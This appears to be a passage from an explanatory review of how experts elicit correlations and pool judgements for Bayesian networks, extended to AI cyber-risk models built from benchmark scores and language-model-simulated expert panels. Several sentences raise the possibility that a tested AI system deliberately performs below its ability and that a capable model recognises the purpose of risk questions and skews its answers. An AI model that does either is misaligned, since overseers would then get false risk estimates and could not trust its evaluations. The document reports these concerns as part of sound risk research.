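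In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six methods in two experiments. Direct estimates were the most accurate, varied least from person to person, and seemed easiest to participants. Training in a method and experience with the variables helped somewhat, and averaging one person's answers from several methods could improve accuracy.

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, a review by Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), gives more detail. The participants were MBA students with basic statistical training, and the variables included height and weight as well as shares and share indices. A seven-point verbal scale did well, and concordance questions were reasonably accurate. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth of the six methods for accuracy. Joint probabilities ranked last and often implied impossible correlations. For example,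 depth and damage cannot both be above their medians in 60% of floods, because each is above its median in only 50%.

Height and weight are much more familiar than most pairs of variables in a risk model. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) suggests that this difference in familiarity, along with differences in the experts' statistical training, may explain why other researchers found direct estimates unreliable. Weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback on correlations, learn to judge them accurately. Researchers also disagree about what a 1982 study by Gokhale and Press shows. Clemen and Reilly cite it as showing that people with statistical training can estimate a correlation reasonably well from a scatterplot, while the 2017 review cites it as showing that they have difficulty.

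### A harder test with air pollution

A network needs several correlations for the same child, most of them conditional on other parents. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested how people assess such correlations. The 14 participants, nine graduate students trained in statistics and five researchers, took part at Delft University of Technology in December 2011. The network's five parents were the monthly sulphur dioxide emissions of groups of power stations, and its one child was the concentration of fine particles at a monitoring site in Alabama.

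The researchers used two versions of this network. One had correlations calculated from real data. In the other, they changed the sizes of the correlations and made one negative. They generated a large data set from each version and sent both sets to the participants a week before a half-day workshop.

Each participant answered a different kind of question for each version. For the exceedance questions, they estimated how often particle concentrations were above their median, first when one group of power stations had above-median emissions and finally when all five groups did. For the other kind, they estimated one correlation directly, then the ratio of each remaining correlation to it. If the first correlation is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.4, the second correlation is 0.2.

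Seven people answered exceedance questions about the real version and ratio questions about the altered one, and the other seven did the reverse. The table gives the average error over the network's seven correlations, two of which linked emissions to each other.

| Questions | Real correlations | Altered correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate, then ratios | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Exceedance | 0.43 | 0.49 |

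The error of 0.23 was significantly smaller than the other three. But the test treated 49 answers from seven people as if they were independent, and a different group answered each kind of question about the real version. A few skilled participants in one group could have produced much of the difference.

For realistic relationships, the result agrees with Clemen and colleagues' finding in favour of direct estimates, but the advantage almost disappeared in the altered version. The real correlations made more physical sense, so participants may have estimated them partly from what they already knew about pollution. The comparison only partly tests direct questions, since four of the five answers about the particles were ratios. Direct estimates therefore look like a reasonable starting point for familiar pairs of variables, but there is little evidence that they work better for the conditional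 correlations of a large network.

### Scoring a whole set of correlations

Errors in single correlations do not show how far the whole joint distribution is from the truth. The researchers considered comparing determinants. The determinant of a correlation matrix is 1 if the variables are uncorrelated and 0 if one of them is an exact linear function of the others. With two variables it is 1 − ρ², so correlations of 0.7 and −0.7 give the same determinant. In the slides *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, Morales Nápoles shows that a three-variable matrix with correlations of 0.91, 0.52 and 0.80 has the same determinant as one in which the first variable is uncorrelated with the other two, which have a correlation of −0.99 with each other.

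Morales-Nápoles and colleagues used the Hellinger distance instead. It measures how little two distributions overlap, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. The dependence calibration score is 1 minus this distance. If T is the true correlation matrix, E is the expert's, and both copulas are normal, the score is

1 − √(1 − (det T × det E)^¼ / √det((T + E)/2))

Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and the adjuster says 0.3. The determinants are 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The average of the two matrices has a correlation of 0.5 and a determinant of 0.75. The fraction is therefore (0.51 × 0.91)^¼ / √0.75 = 0.953, the distance is √(1 − 0.953) = 0.22, and the score is 0.78.

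That looks like a good score for a poor answer. Other answers to the same question would score as follows.

| Stated correlation (truth 0.7) | Score |
|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.36 |

An adjuster who sees no relationship still scores 0.69, so the scores take some practice to interpret. Overstating a strong correlation lowers the score more than understating it by the same amount, because the distribution narrows quickly as the correlation approaches 1. An answer of 0.99 even scores lower than an answer of −0.7, which has the wrong sign.

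Scores also fall as the number of variables grows. An adjuster who said 0.3 instead of 0.7 for each of five unrelated pairs would score 0.54 for the whole set. Analysts should therefore compare scores only between experts who answered about the same variables.

The score measures how close an expert's single best estimates of the correlations are, as a set, to the true values. Its name is slightly misleading, because it does not test whether experts know how uncertain they are. The formula above also assumes a normal copula, so experts get no credit for knowing that extreme depths and extreme damage tend to occur together. A later study of rain in the Netherlands, described in the 2017 review, applied the Hellinger distance to a Gumbel copula to credit this kind of knowledge.

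In the air pollution experiment, the average score for the real version was 0.48 with ratio questions and 0.51 with exceedance questions. For the altered version, the averages were 0.25 and 0.31. The differences between question types were not significant, so the advantage of ratio questions on single correlations did not extend to whole matrices. Individual scores varied much more, ranging from 0.09 to 0.87 with ratio questions about the real version. The best participant's matrix was about as close to the truth as one calculated from a random sample of 300 records might be.

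### Good scores on one task, poor scores on the other

Ten of the 20 questions each participant answered also served as calibration questions for the classical model. The table compares the two kinds of score for one group.

| Participant | Classical calibration score | Dependence score, real version | Dependence score, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.036 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
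| E | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| L | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| M | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| G | 0.0006 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| J | below 0.000001 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

F was by far the best calibrated but had one of the two worst dependence scores in both versions. G was poorly calibrated but had the best set of correlations for the real version. Seven people are too few to show how common this pattern is, but their results mean that one score cannot be used in place of the other.

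The dependence scores seem to measure something stable. Participants in this group who did well on one version tended to do well on the other (rank correlation about 0.8), even though the questions and correlations had changed. In the other group, the rank correlation was about 0.4.

Choosing weights with the wrong score would have made the combined correlations much worse. The classical model gives all the weight in this group to F, whose correlations scored 0.12 and 0.09, whereas a simple average of all seven matrices scored 0.66 and 0.37. An analyst building a copula network can avoid this problem by using one set of weights for the marginal distributions and another for the correlations.

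### Why calibration questions about dependence are scarce

An analyst needs only one number to test an adjuster on the average repair bill in a town, but testing the adjuster on a correlation requires records of both depth and damage for many houses. If 30 houses show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, so the value used to check the adjuster's answer is itself very uncertain. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side requires nearly 900 houses.

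Estimating conditional correlations takes even more data. If five independent parents must all be above their medians, only one record in 32 qualifies. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating 500,000 records from a fitted model, which works only if there is already data to fit the model to.

It is also hard to choose a subject for the test questions. If the analyst has plenty of joint data on depth and damage, the model does not need the expert's correlation, but a good score on another subject may not carry over. Weather is a convenient source of questions because rain gauges record the amount and duration of rain together. In an example from Rotterdam by Werner and colleagues, the expert estimates what percentage of the longest 5% of rain events (over 4 hours) are also among the heaviest 5% (over 6 mm). But an expert who answers this well may know little about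 buildings, which was a difficulty in the Dutch study of air handling units.

### Averaging the experts' correlations

Averaging people's estimates improves accuracy for correlations, as it does for single quantities. In Clemen and Reilly's pilot, the students' average direct estimates were off by 0.11 over the three pairs, less than half the typical student's error of 0.24. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that adding more experts generally improved accuracy much more than asking the same expert in more ways. Each extra expert helped less than the one before, and the greatest improvement came from averaging only the experts who did particularly well individually.

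In the air pollution experiment, the best pool for the real version combined the matrices of G and M, who had answered ratio questions. It scored 0.95, compared with 0.87 for G and 0.75 for M. One of the true correlations between emissions was 0.58. G had said 0.48 and M 0.76, so their errors partly cancelled and the weighted average was 0.61.

The researchers chose these weights using the same correlations they used to score the pool, so 0.95 does not measure how well the method would work on new questions. For the altered version, this procedure gave all the weight to the best participant in each group. Equal weights did nearly as well in one of the four cases, scoring 0.74 against 0.76.

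Before averaging, the analyst should make sure that all the experts are using the same marginal distributions. Werner and colleagues warn that experts otherwise rely on their own unstated distributions, so their answers are not comparable. For example, "above the median depth" could mean over 0.5 metres to one adjuster and over 1.5 metres to another.

Averaging the experts' correlations can also lose a belief they share. If one expert gives a correlation of 0.9 and another −0.9, the average is zero, and the normal copula then treats the variables as independent, even though both experts think that one variable strongly predicts the other. Averaging their joint distributions instead would preserve the dependence, but the result would no longer have a normal copula.

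### Two experts who agree on independence

Suppose two pumps protect a town, and two engineers estimate how likely each pump is to fail in the next flood. Both engineers think the pumps fail independently. The pessimist gives each pump a 0.9 probability of failing, and the optimist gives each 0.1.

The pessimist's probability that both pumps fail is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the optimist's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the average is 0.41. But the average probability that a particular pump fails is 0.5, and if the pumps were independent, both would fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Pooling has therefore made the failures dependent, although both engineers believe they are independent.

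The dependence comes from the analyst's doubt about which engineer is right. If the first pump fails, the pessimist becomes more credible, so the probability that the second pump fails rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. This is reasonable if the engineers disagree about something that affects both pumps, such as the quality of the manufacturer. If their disagreements about the two pumps are unrelated, 0.25 is a better estimate of the probability that both fail.

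Averaging can also break the conditional independences represented by missing arrows in a network. Suppose rainfall affects damage only through depth. With a normal copula, the correlation between rainfall and damage must then equal the rainfall–depth correlation times the depth–damage correlation. One expert gives 0.9 for both links, which implies 0.81, and another gives 0.3 for both, which implies 0.09. Averaging their matrices gives 0.6 for each link and 0.45 for rainfall and damage. The result is a valid correlation matrix, but the graph requires 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Rainfall therefore still helps to predict damage when the depth is known, with a conditional correlation of 0.14. Averaging only the correlations on the arrows and recalculating the rest preserves the conditional independence.

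Werner and colleagues argue that analysts should insist on keeping independence when there is a structural reason for it, such as a graph the experts have discussed. They see less reason to keep it when several experts merely happen to give numbers that imply independence.

### Pooling before or after conditioning

When pooling experts' judgements, averaging their conditional distributions can give a different result from averaging their joint distributions and then conditioning. Suppose one adjuster thinks that 40% of floods are deep and that 80% of deep floods do heavy damage, while another thinks that 10% are deep and that 40% of those do heavy damage. With equal weights, the first method gives a 60% probability of heavy damage in a deep flood, and the second gives 72%.

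The average of the two conditional probabilities is 0.60. To pool the joint distributions instead, the analyst averages the two probabilities of a deep flood with heavy damage, 0.32 and 0.04, to get 0.18. The average probability of a deep flood is 0.25, so the pooled probability of heavy damage given a deep flood is 0.18/0.25 = 0.72. This is higher than 0.60 because a deep flood is evidence for the adjuster who gave it the higher probability, so that adjuster's weight rises from 50% to 80%.

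An analyst may not want this shift in weight, because knowing how often the river rises and knowing what water does to a house are different kinds of expertise. A deep flood provides little evidence about who is right about houses. Averaging each row of the table avoids the shift. If the adjusters agreed on how often floods are deep, the two procedures would give the same answer.

It also matters here whether a value is learned or set. When a sluice gate sets the depth, the depth provides no evidence about which adjuster is right, so both keep their original weights and the answer is 0.60. An analyst who accepts 0.72 for a depth read from a tidemark should still use 0.60 to judge the effect of the gate.

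Another option is geometric pooling, in which the analyst multiplies the experts' probabilities for each combination of states, takes the square root if there are two experts, and rescales the results to add up to one. Conditioning before or after pooling gives the same answer. For the two pumps, this method also preserves independence. It does not always do so in a larger network, where disagreement about damage can create a dependence between depth and warning time. If any expert gives a combination zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero.

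Another option is to add a variable for which expert is right, with an arrow to every variable the experts disagree about. Each expert's independence assumptions then hold given that the expert is right, and the whole network matches the average of the experts' joint distributions.

| Method | Both pumps fail | Heavy damage given deep water | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the joint distributions | 0.41 | 0.72 | The average probability of every event |
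| Average each row of the tables | 0.25 | 0.60 | The graph and the average of each row |
| Geometric pooling | 0.25 | 0.62 | The same answer before or after conditioning |
| Add the expert as a variable | 0.41 | 0.72 if learned, 0.60 if set | Each expert's own network and the average probability of every event |

When the experts have agreed on a network's graph, averaging each row is the simplest choice, but it can understate the chance that several things go wrong together. An analyst worried about joint failures can add the expert as a variable, or run each expert's network separately and compare the results. In 37% of the case studies in the 2017 review, the publication did not describe how the analysts had combined the experts' judgements.

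## Linking AI capability to risk with expert judgement

Since 2025, researchers have used expert judgement to model the risks from AI much as an analyst would model flood damage. The parent is an AI system's capability, and the child is a risk factor, such as the probability that one step of a cyberattack succeeds. Hardly any records link the two, so experts have to supply the conditional distribution. Most of this work concerns criminals who use large language models.

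### A benchmark task as the value of the parent

AI capability has no natural unit, as depth does, so the modellers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, with a single child variable, the probability that a criminal group succeeds in developing working malware. They told the experts that this probability was 25% without AI. They then chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, and ordered them by how long the fastest human team took: 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest one its AI system could solve.

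Seven experts answered all the questions in a two-hour online workshop. The panel estimated 30% to 35% for AI systems of the time and 40% to 65% for a system that could solve the hardest tasks. The researchers left out two experts' responses because those experts had misread the question.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turned the pilot into a general procedure. It defines a system's hardest task as one that the system solves more than nine times in ten, while also solving everything easier and usually failing at anything harder. Real systems don't always fit this pattern, and two of them may pass the same tasks in a different order, so the analyst has to approximate when placing them on the scale. If a benchmark has no solving times, a language model ranks the tasks in several ways, a voting rule combines the rankings, and human experts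 check the result.

The procedure uses about five tasks per risk factor. In effect, the expert describes a continuous child for five states of a discrete parent, and interpolation supplies the values in between. For example, if a panel estimates 38% for the 123-minute task and 50% for the 244-minute task, a system whose limit is 180 minutes is assigned about 44%. Each factor has only one benchmark because adding a second as another parent would raise the number of cases from five to 25.

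Solving a puzzle does little harm by itself, so the experts treat the score as evidence of what else the system could probably do. Training a system on the benchmark's tasks raises its score but may not raise the risk, so the elicited curve applies only to systems that reached their scores without such training.

### From five answers to annual damage

For each task, an expert answers the four questions of the IDEA procedure, and the analyst fits a probability distribution to the best guess, the range and the stated confidence. For example, if an expert's best guess for a step is 40%, with 80% confidence in a range of 25% to 60%, the analyst could fit a beta distribution with α = 5 and β = 7, which peaks at 40% and puts 79% of its probability in that range.

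Some factors are amounts rather than probabilities, such as the number of criminal groups. For these, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. Its peak is at m, and its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

The software chooses the two limits so that the curve fits the expert's range. A simulation then combines the factors:

1. Pick one expert at random.
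2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions at the chosen capability level.
3. Multiply the number of groups, the attempts per group per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.
4. Repeat many times.

For example, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and damage of 0.5 million dollars per success, cause 50 million dollars of damage a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the total rises about fivefold, to 253 million dollars. Modest changes in the experts' answers can therefore change the result a lot.

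The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about averages, so the simulated range shows uncertainty about damage in an average year, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate total harm where rare disasters cause much of it, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

### Nine experts and one risk model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine kinds of cybercrime and espionage. They used Cybench and BountyBench, the latter of which tests AI systems on real software flaws. A human panel covered only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand money.

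The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten risk factors with five tasks each, so each of the two rounds required 50 estimates with ranges and written reasons. To save time, the researchers skipped factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI. Even so, completing one model can take a panel up to a month of part-time work.

The experts disagreed much more about amounts than about probabilities. Their disagreement about amounts also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some answers also suggested fatigue or confusion. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

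The researchers had no true answers against which to score calibration, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The rank correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some experts apparently took little account of how much they differed from their colleagues. This is a weak test, though, because a confident outlier may be right.

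### Language models as experts

Spending a month on each risk model is too slow for nine models with thousands of numbers, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to stand in for the experts. They wrote profiles of five specialists, each with a particular background, and averaged the answers. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and within 15% in every case.

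Simulated and human experts agreed less closely on amounts, with simulated estimates up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If simulated experts estimate the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage each 55% lower, their total is about 11 times lower. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. Close agreement on probabilities is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the risk itself.

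The simulated experts also differed less from one another, and their risk estimates did not always rise with capability. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which makes no sense if a system that solves the harder task also solves the easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model's estimates may have reflected each task's relevance to the attack, or a more accurate ranking of difficulty than the official one. The human experts saw all five tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising estimates.

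The other eight models have only simulated estimates. Seven of the nine models showed more risk with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, but two showed less. The simulated experts explained that AI tools of the time would cause skilled attackers extra trouble, but part of the decrease came from the shape of their distributions. For example, if damage without AI has a best guess of 0.5 million dollars and limits of 0.1 and 5 million, the mean is 1.18 million. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to 0.6 million for attacks with AI but narrows the limits to 0.3 and 1.2 million, the mean falls to 0.65 million. The model would then show AI nearly halving the damage, even though the expert thinks AI makes attacks slightly worse.

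In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Their method follows the Delphi procedure, which resembles IDEA but uses an anonymous written summary instead of a discussion. Language models play both the experts and the mediator who writes the summary.

Since nobody can observe the true risk, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the simulated expert panels on something they could check. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the other scores. On three benchmarks, the estimates from panels simulated with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for using the average of the other systems. The correlation largely disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, so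 the panels were using knowledge about the systems. The panels' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so simulated experts, like human experts, tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies, because predicting a benchmark score is easier than predicting what criminals will do with the system. In the malware pilot, the two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of these groups by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from it by 12.8. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' estimates were again close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged from them for the numbers of attackers and attempts. In a study of ice sheets and sea level, their estimates were closest to the human panel's for the near future.

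One disagreement came from a badly worded condition. The ransomware briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. After the condition was spelled out, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Lorenz and Fritz could find and fix the mistake because the language models had written out their reasoning and the elicitation was easy to repeat.

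The five profiles should not be treated as five independent experts. In the first round of the ransomware study, two profiles on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same profile on two different language models differed by 4.8. After the discussion round, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models only shrank to 4.4. An analyst who wants a realistic spread of opinion should therefore use several language models and look at their first-round answers.

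Other researchers have used language models to supply prior distributions, which describe what is known about a statistical model's coefficients before any data are collected. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such tests. Capstick's team built AutoElicit, which generates priors for linear models that a human expert can improve by describing relevant knowledge in ordinary language. The team tested it on well-defined prediction tasks such as medical classification, whereas the variables in AI risk models are vaguer. Selby's team found that language models can produce informative priors, but the models are biased towards well-documented settings and produce different priors from one another.

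### Networks with a few states per variable

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network of AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour and defences, rather than a model that follows one attack from start to finish. The network would estimate the probability that risk has reached a level, such as "high" or "intolerable", at which a developer or regulator should act. It has separate variables for defences, whereas Murray and colleagues' models leave out how defenders might respond to AI.

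Jackson and colleagues expect most variables to have a small set of states, which again leads to large probability tables. If the risk level has four states and four parents with three states each, its table has 81 rows and 243 free parameters. They suggest that a network with both discrete and continuous variables might work best.

They also propose treating each expert's answer as a small set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert says 30% and the analyst counts this as three successes in ten cases. If 20 real cases then include ten successes, the estimate moves to (3 + 10)/(10 + 20), or 43%. This makes it easy to add data later. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so it would be safer to base the number of imaginary cases on the calibration questions described earlier.

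The ransomware model combines a Bayesian network with a simulation that draws from distributions experts supplied. Jackson and colleagues, by contrast, present their networks as an alternative to simulation, which they consider more dependent on historical data.

Results from experiments with people can also serve as the parent variable, in place of benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues describe two studies from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation: one by Halstead and Righetti on AI-enabled computer worms (self-spreading programs), and one by Righetti on bioterrorism. Both convert hypothetical results, from benchmarks or from experiments with people, into estimates of catastrophic risk. For one question, experts suppose that AI raises the share of science students who can complete a dangerous laboratory task by ten percentage points, then estimate how much more likely a deliberate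 epidemic becomes. A measured change in what people can do is closer to the harm than a score on puzzles, so the expert has less to guess. However, such experiments are expensive, and their results soon become outdated as AI improves.

### Capabilities that rise together

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson and colleagues' first major objection is that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although AI capabilities tend to rise together. The number of pairs that could be correlated rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten parameters. Asking an expert about every pair would nearly double the work on the ransomware model.

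The model correctly multiplies the probabilities of the steps, because each expert estimates the chance that a step succeeds given that the previous one did, and a failed step ends the attack. But the expert is unsure of each probability for similar reasons, so the uncertainties are correlated. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the expert thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If these uncertainties are independent, the average probability of a successful attack is 0.5⁴, or 6%. If AI turns out to be useful at either all four steps or none, so that the probabilities are all 0.7 or all 0.3, the average is (0.3⁴ + 0.7⁴)/2, or 12%.

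Murray and colleagues partly address the dependence between steps in two ways. First, their simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time, so it keeps the difference between an expert who says 0.3 throughout and one who says 0.7 throughout, as in the example of the two engineers and the pumps. But it draws each value separately from that expert's ranges, which loses any dependence within those ranges. Second, they argue that the benchmark score, as a shared parent, accounts for some of the correlation between steps. That holds for skills the benchmark measures, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, for example. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ in that skill and in every step that relies on it.

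An analyst could add another shared parent or use a copula. Murray and colleagues mention both options but left out copulas for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues accept that extra parameters may be too uncertain to be worth adding, and see this as a reason to build smaller models. A simpler remedy might be to ask about an imaginary result, as Hosack does. For example, an analyst could ask what the expert would say about the other steps if the first turned out to succeed 70% of the time instead of 50%. Comparing two AI systems requires the same care, because an expert who overestimates the risk from one probably overestimates the risk from the other.

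Testing can also make every risk factor too low at once, if the testers do not bring out an AI system's full ability or the system deliberately performs below it. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter once the models include it.

### Benchmarks that AI systems have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when the best AI systems solve nearly all of it. The elicited curve then gives the same risk for a system that barely solves the hardest task and for one that is far more capable. Workshop participants gave several reasons to doubt benchmark data, including saturation and the risk that developers game the tests.

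Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that were far from saturated. In October 2025, the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They also point out that their experts answered questions about hypothetical systems, so the curve covers capabilities that did not yet exist. This keeps the curve useful for a little longer, but the field moves fast and those scores are now more than a year old.

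The analyst can switch to a harder benchmark, but then needs new answers from the experts. Simulated experts could help with this. In one check, Murray and colleagues took AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, and had the language model estimate the same risk factor from each score. The two estimates never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. If human experts were equally consistent, which nobody has tested yet, a change of benchmark would not cause a sudden jump in the estimated risk. In the longer term, Murray and colleagues want to combine several benchmarks into a single underlying measure of capability.

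### No outcomes to test against

Insurers can check a flood model against decades of claims. Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes described by AI risk models, by contrast, have not happened, and that waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Even for ordinary cybercrime, victims often don't report attacks, and incident reports seldom record whether the attacker used AI. As fewer attackers work without AI, it will also become harder to estimate what the risk would be without it.

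Murray and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model rather than the whole. Researchers can give an AI system to some volunteers but not others, then compare how many in each group complete a task. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions for such experiments in advance. They also make one real-world prediction, that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, attacks by certain ransomware groups should increase enough for security companies to notice. Such a rise would support the model but not prove it, because AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

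Models can be useful for some decisions without being accurate. Two models may disagree about annual damage but agree on which defence reduces it most, and the workshop paper treats such agreement as a good sign. But a regulator who wants to ban systems above a fixed level of risk needs an accurate estimate of that risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

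### AI systems that estimate the risk from AI

The workshop paper also warns that using language models to estimate the danger of language models is circular. The estimating models may share blind spots with the systems they assess, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and skew its answers. Agreement with human experts offers limited reassurance, since the two human groups in the malware pilot disagreed so much with each other.

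The modellers reply that few people understand both AI and the relevant field, and that these experts' time is expensive, so a language model would be useful even if it only matched them. Murray and colleagues still call the method experimental, and they had one cybersecurity expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues also favour combining automated estimates with human oversight.

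How much a reviewer catches is uncertain. Murray and colleagues ran a small test on the estimates for attacks without AI, which people had also drafted in advance. They gave one expert 12 probabilities, changed three of them, and warned that some might be false. The expert commented on all three, and the researchers consider the test a success. But when they had raised a probability from 50% to 85%, the expert called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. For another, raised from 70% to 90%, the expert said only that the estimates felt a little high. The expert objected clearly to the third, which they had cut from 90% to 25%. Seeing a finished number may anchor a reviewer, so asking for the expert's own estimate first would be safer.

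## Why continuous elicitation has lagged behind discrete elicitation

Most people who build networks with experts simplify continuous quantities, much as the AI risk models reduce a system's capability to five benchmark tasks. *Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 72 networks for risks such as oil spills and invasive species. Only one was continuous and two combined continuous and discrete variables, although pollution levels and fish stocks vary continuously.

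### Where the gap is

In their 2022 oyster study, Hanea and colleagues write that experts have been giving structured descriptions of single continuous quantities for about 30 years, but call the elicitation of correlations "fairly new in comparison". In 2017, Werner and colleagues also found extensive guidance on single quantities and very little on dependence. Mikkola and colleagues, who reviewed elicitation for the parameters of statistical models, report that researchers have studied methods for one parameter extensively, but that many methods for several parameters at once are hard to apply beyond textbook examples. Researchers had demonstrated one of the most flexible of these methods on only two parameters.

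Continuous elicitation has lagged in describing how flood damage changes with depth and warning time, but not really in getting a loss adjuster to give three quantiles for the damage from one kind of flood.

Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which experts had judged dependence. About 61% of the models were Bayesian networks, but that figure includes some continuous networks, so it overstates the share of discrete ones. The experts for these networks mostly gave single conditional probabilities or chose from a scale of words. Copulas were much rarer, and most of the experience with them came from banking and insurance.

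Discrete elicitation is ahead of continuous elicitation, but it is still difficult. Renooij called it "a major obstacle" to building networks in a 2001 overview, which covered only discrete distributions because its subject was Bayesian networks. Discrete elicitation is also poorly documented. In *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025) checked 15 application papers. Fewer than half had used experts to quantify the network, and only half of those described how. The sample is small, and the team had used five of the papers to design its checklist.

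Continuous elicitation could lag because fewer analysts use it or because researchers know less about which methods work, and these two problems may have different causes.

### The number of questions

A copula network often needs fewer numbers than a set of probability tables, so the number of questions cannot fully explain why continuous elicitation has lagged. Mikkola and colleagues object that a normal copula scales poorly because the expert has to specify a full covariance matrix, which for ten variables means ten variances and 45 covariances. The objection is fair for a statistical model without a graph, but a network with ten variables and 12 arrows needs only 12 correlations.

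Werner and colleagues distinguish the amount of information an expert has to give from its complexity. Giving four correlations might take an adjuster more or less effort than giving 20 probabilities. Blomaard and colleagues counted every number as equally burdensome in their comparison of shortcuts because they had no better measure, and they doubt that anyone can quantify the differences. Published counts of questions are therefore a poor measure of how tired or confused an expert will be.

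### The difficulty of the questions

Table questions are difficult too. Drury and colleagues note that people without training in probability struggle with questions about several interacting causes. Werner and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Zagorecki and Druzdzel used a fictional rock that could defy gravity. Participants changed the settings of three causes, watched what happened and then estimated the probabilities. They were most accurate when they gave the inputs for a noisy-OR formula with a leak, and least accurate when they gave the conditional probabilities directly. They had also just watched the rock's behaviour, an advantage most experts don't have.

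Some continuous questions do work well. In 2010, Revie, Bedford and Walls compared five ways of eliciting how two quantities vary together, using pairs such as the height and weight of male students. In the most accurate method, people gave the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of one quantity given a known value of the other, and said how its expected value would change. This method produced no inconsistent answers. In the least successful method, people said how uncertain they would still be about one quantity after learning the other. Many of their answers implied a zero or negative correlation, although all the true correlations were positive.

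An adjuster can picture a house in 2 metres of water much more easily than a correlation between warning time and damage among floods of equal depth. The difficulty therefore seems to come from abstract questions rather than from continuous variables. This is a reason to ask experts for quantiles at chosen values of the parent variables, though the experiment tested only pairs of variables, most of them familiar.

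Analysts can sometimes replace an abstract question with several concrete ones. Suppose an insurer wants to know how often extreme car claims accompany extreme building claims. In a method by Arbenz and Canestraro, the expert lists the possible causes of extreme building claims, then judges how likely each cause is to produce extreme car claims as well.

| Cause | Probability of this cause, given extreme building claims | Probability of extreme car claims, given this cause | Product |
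|---|---|---|---|
| Hail | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| River flood | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Earthquake | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

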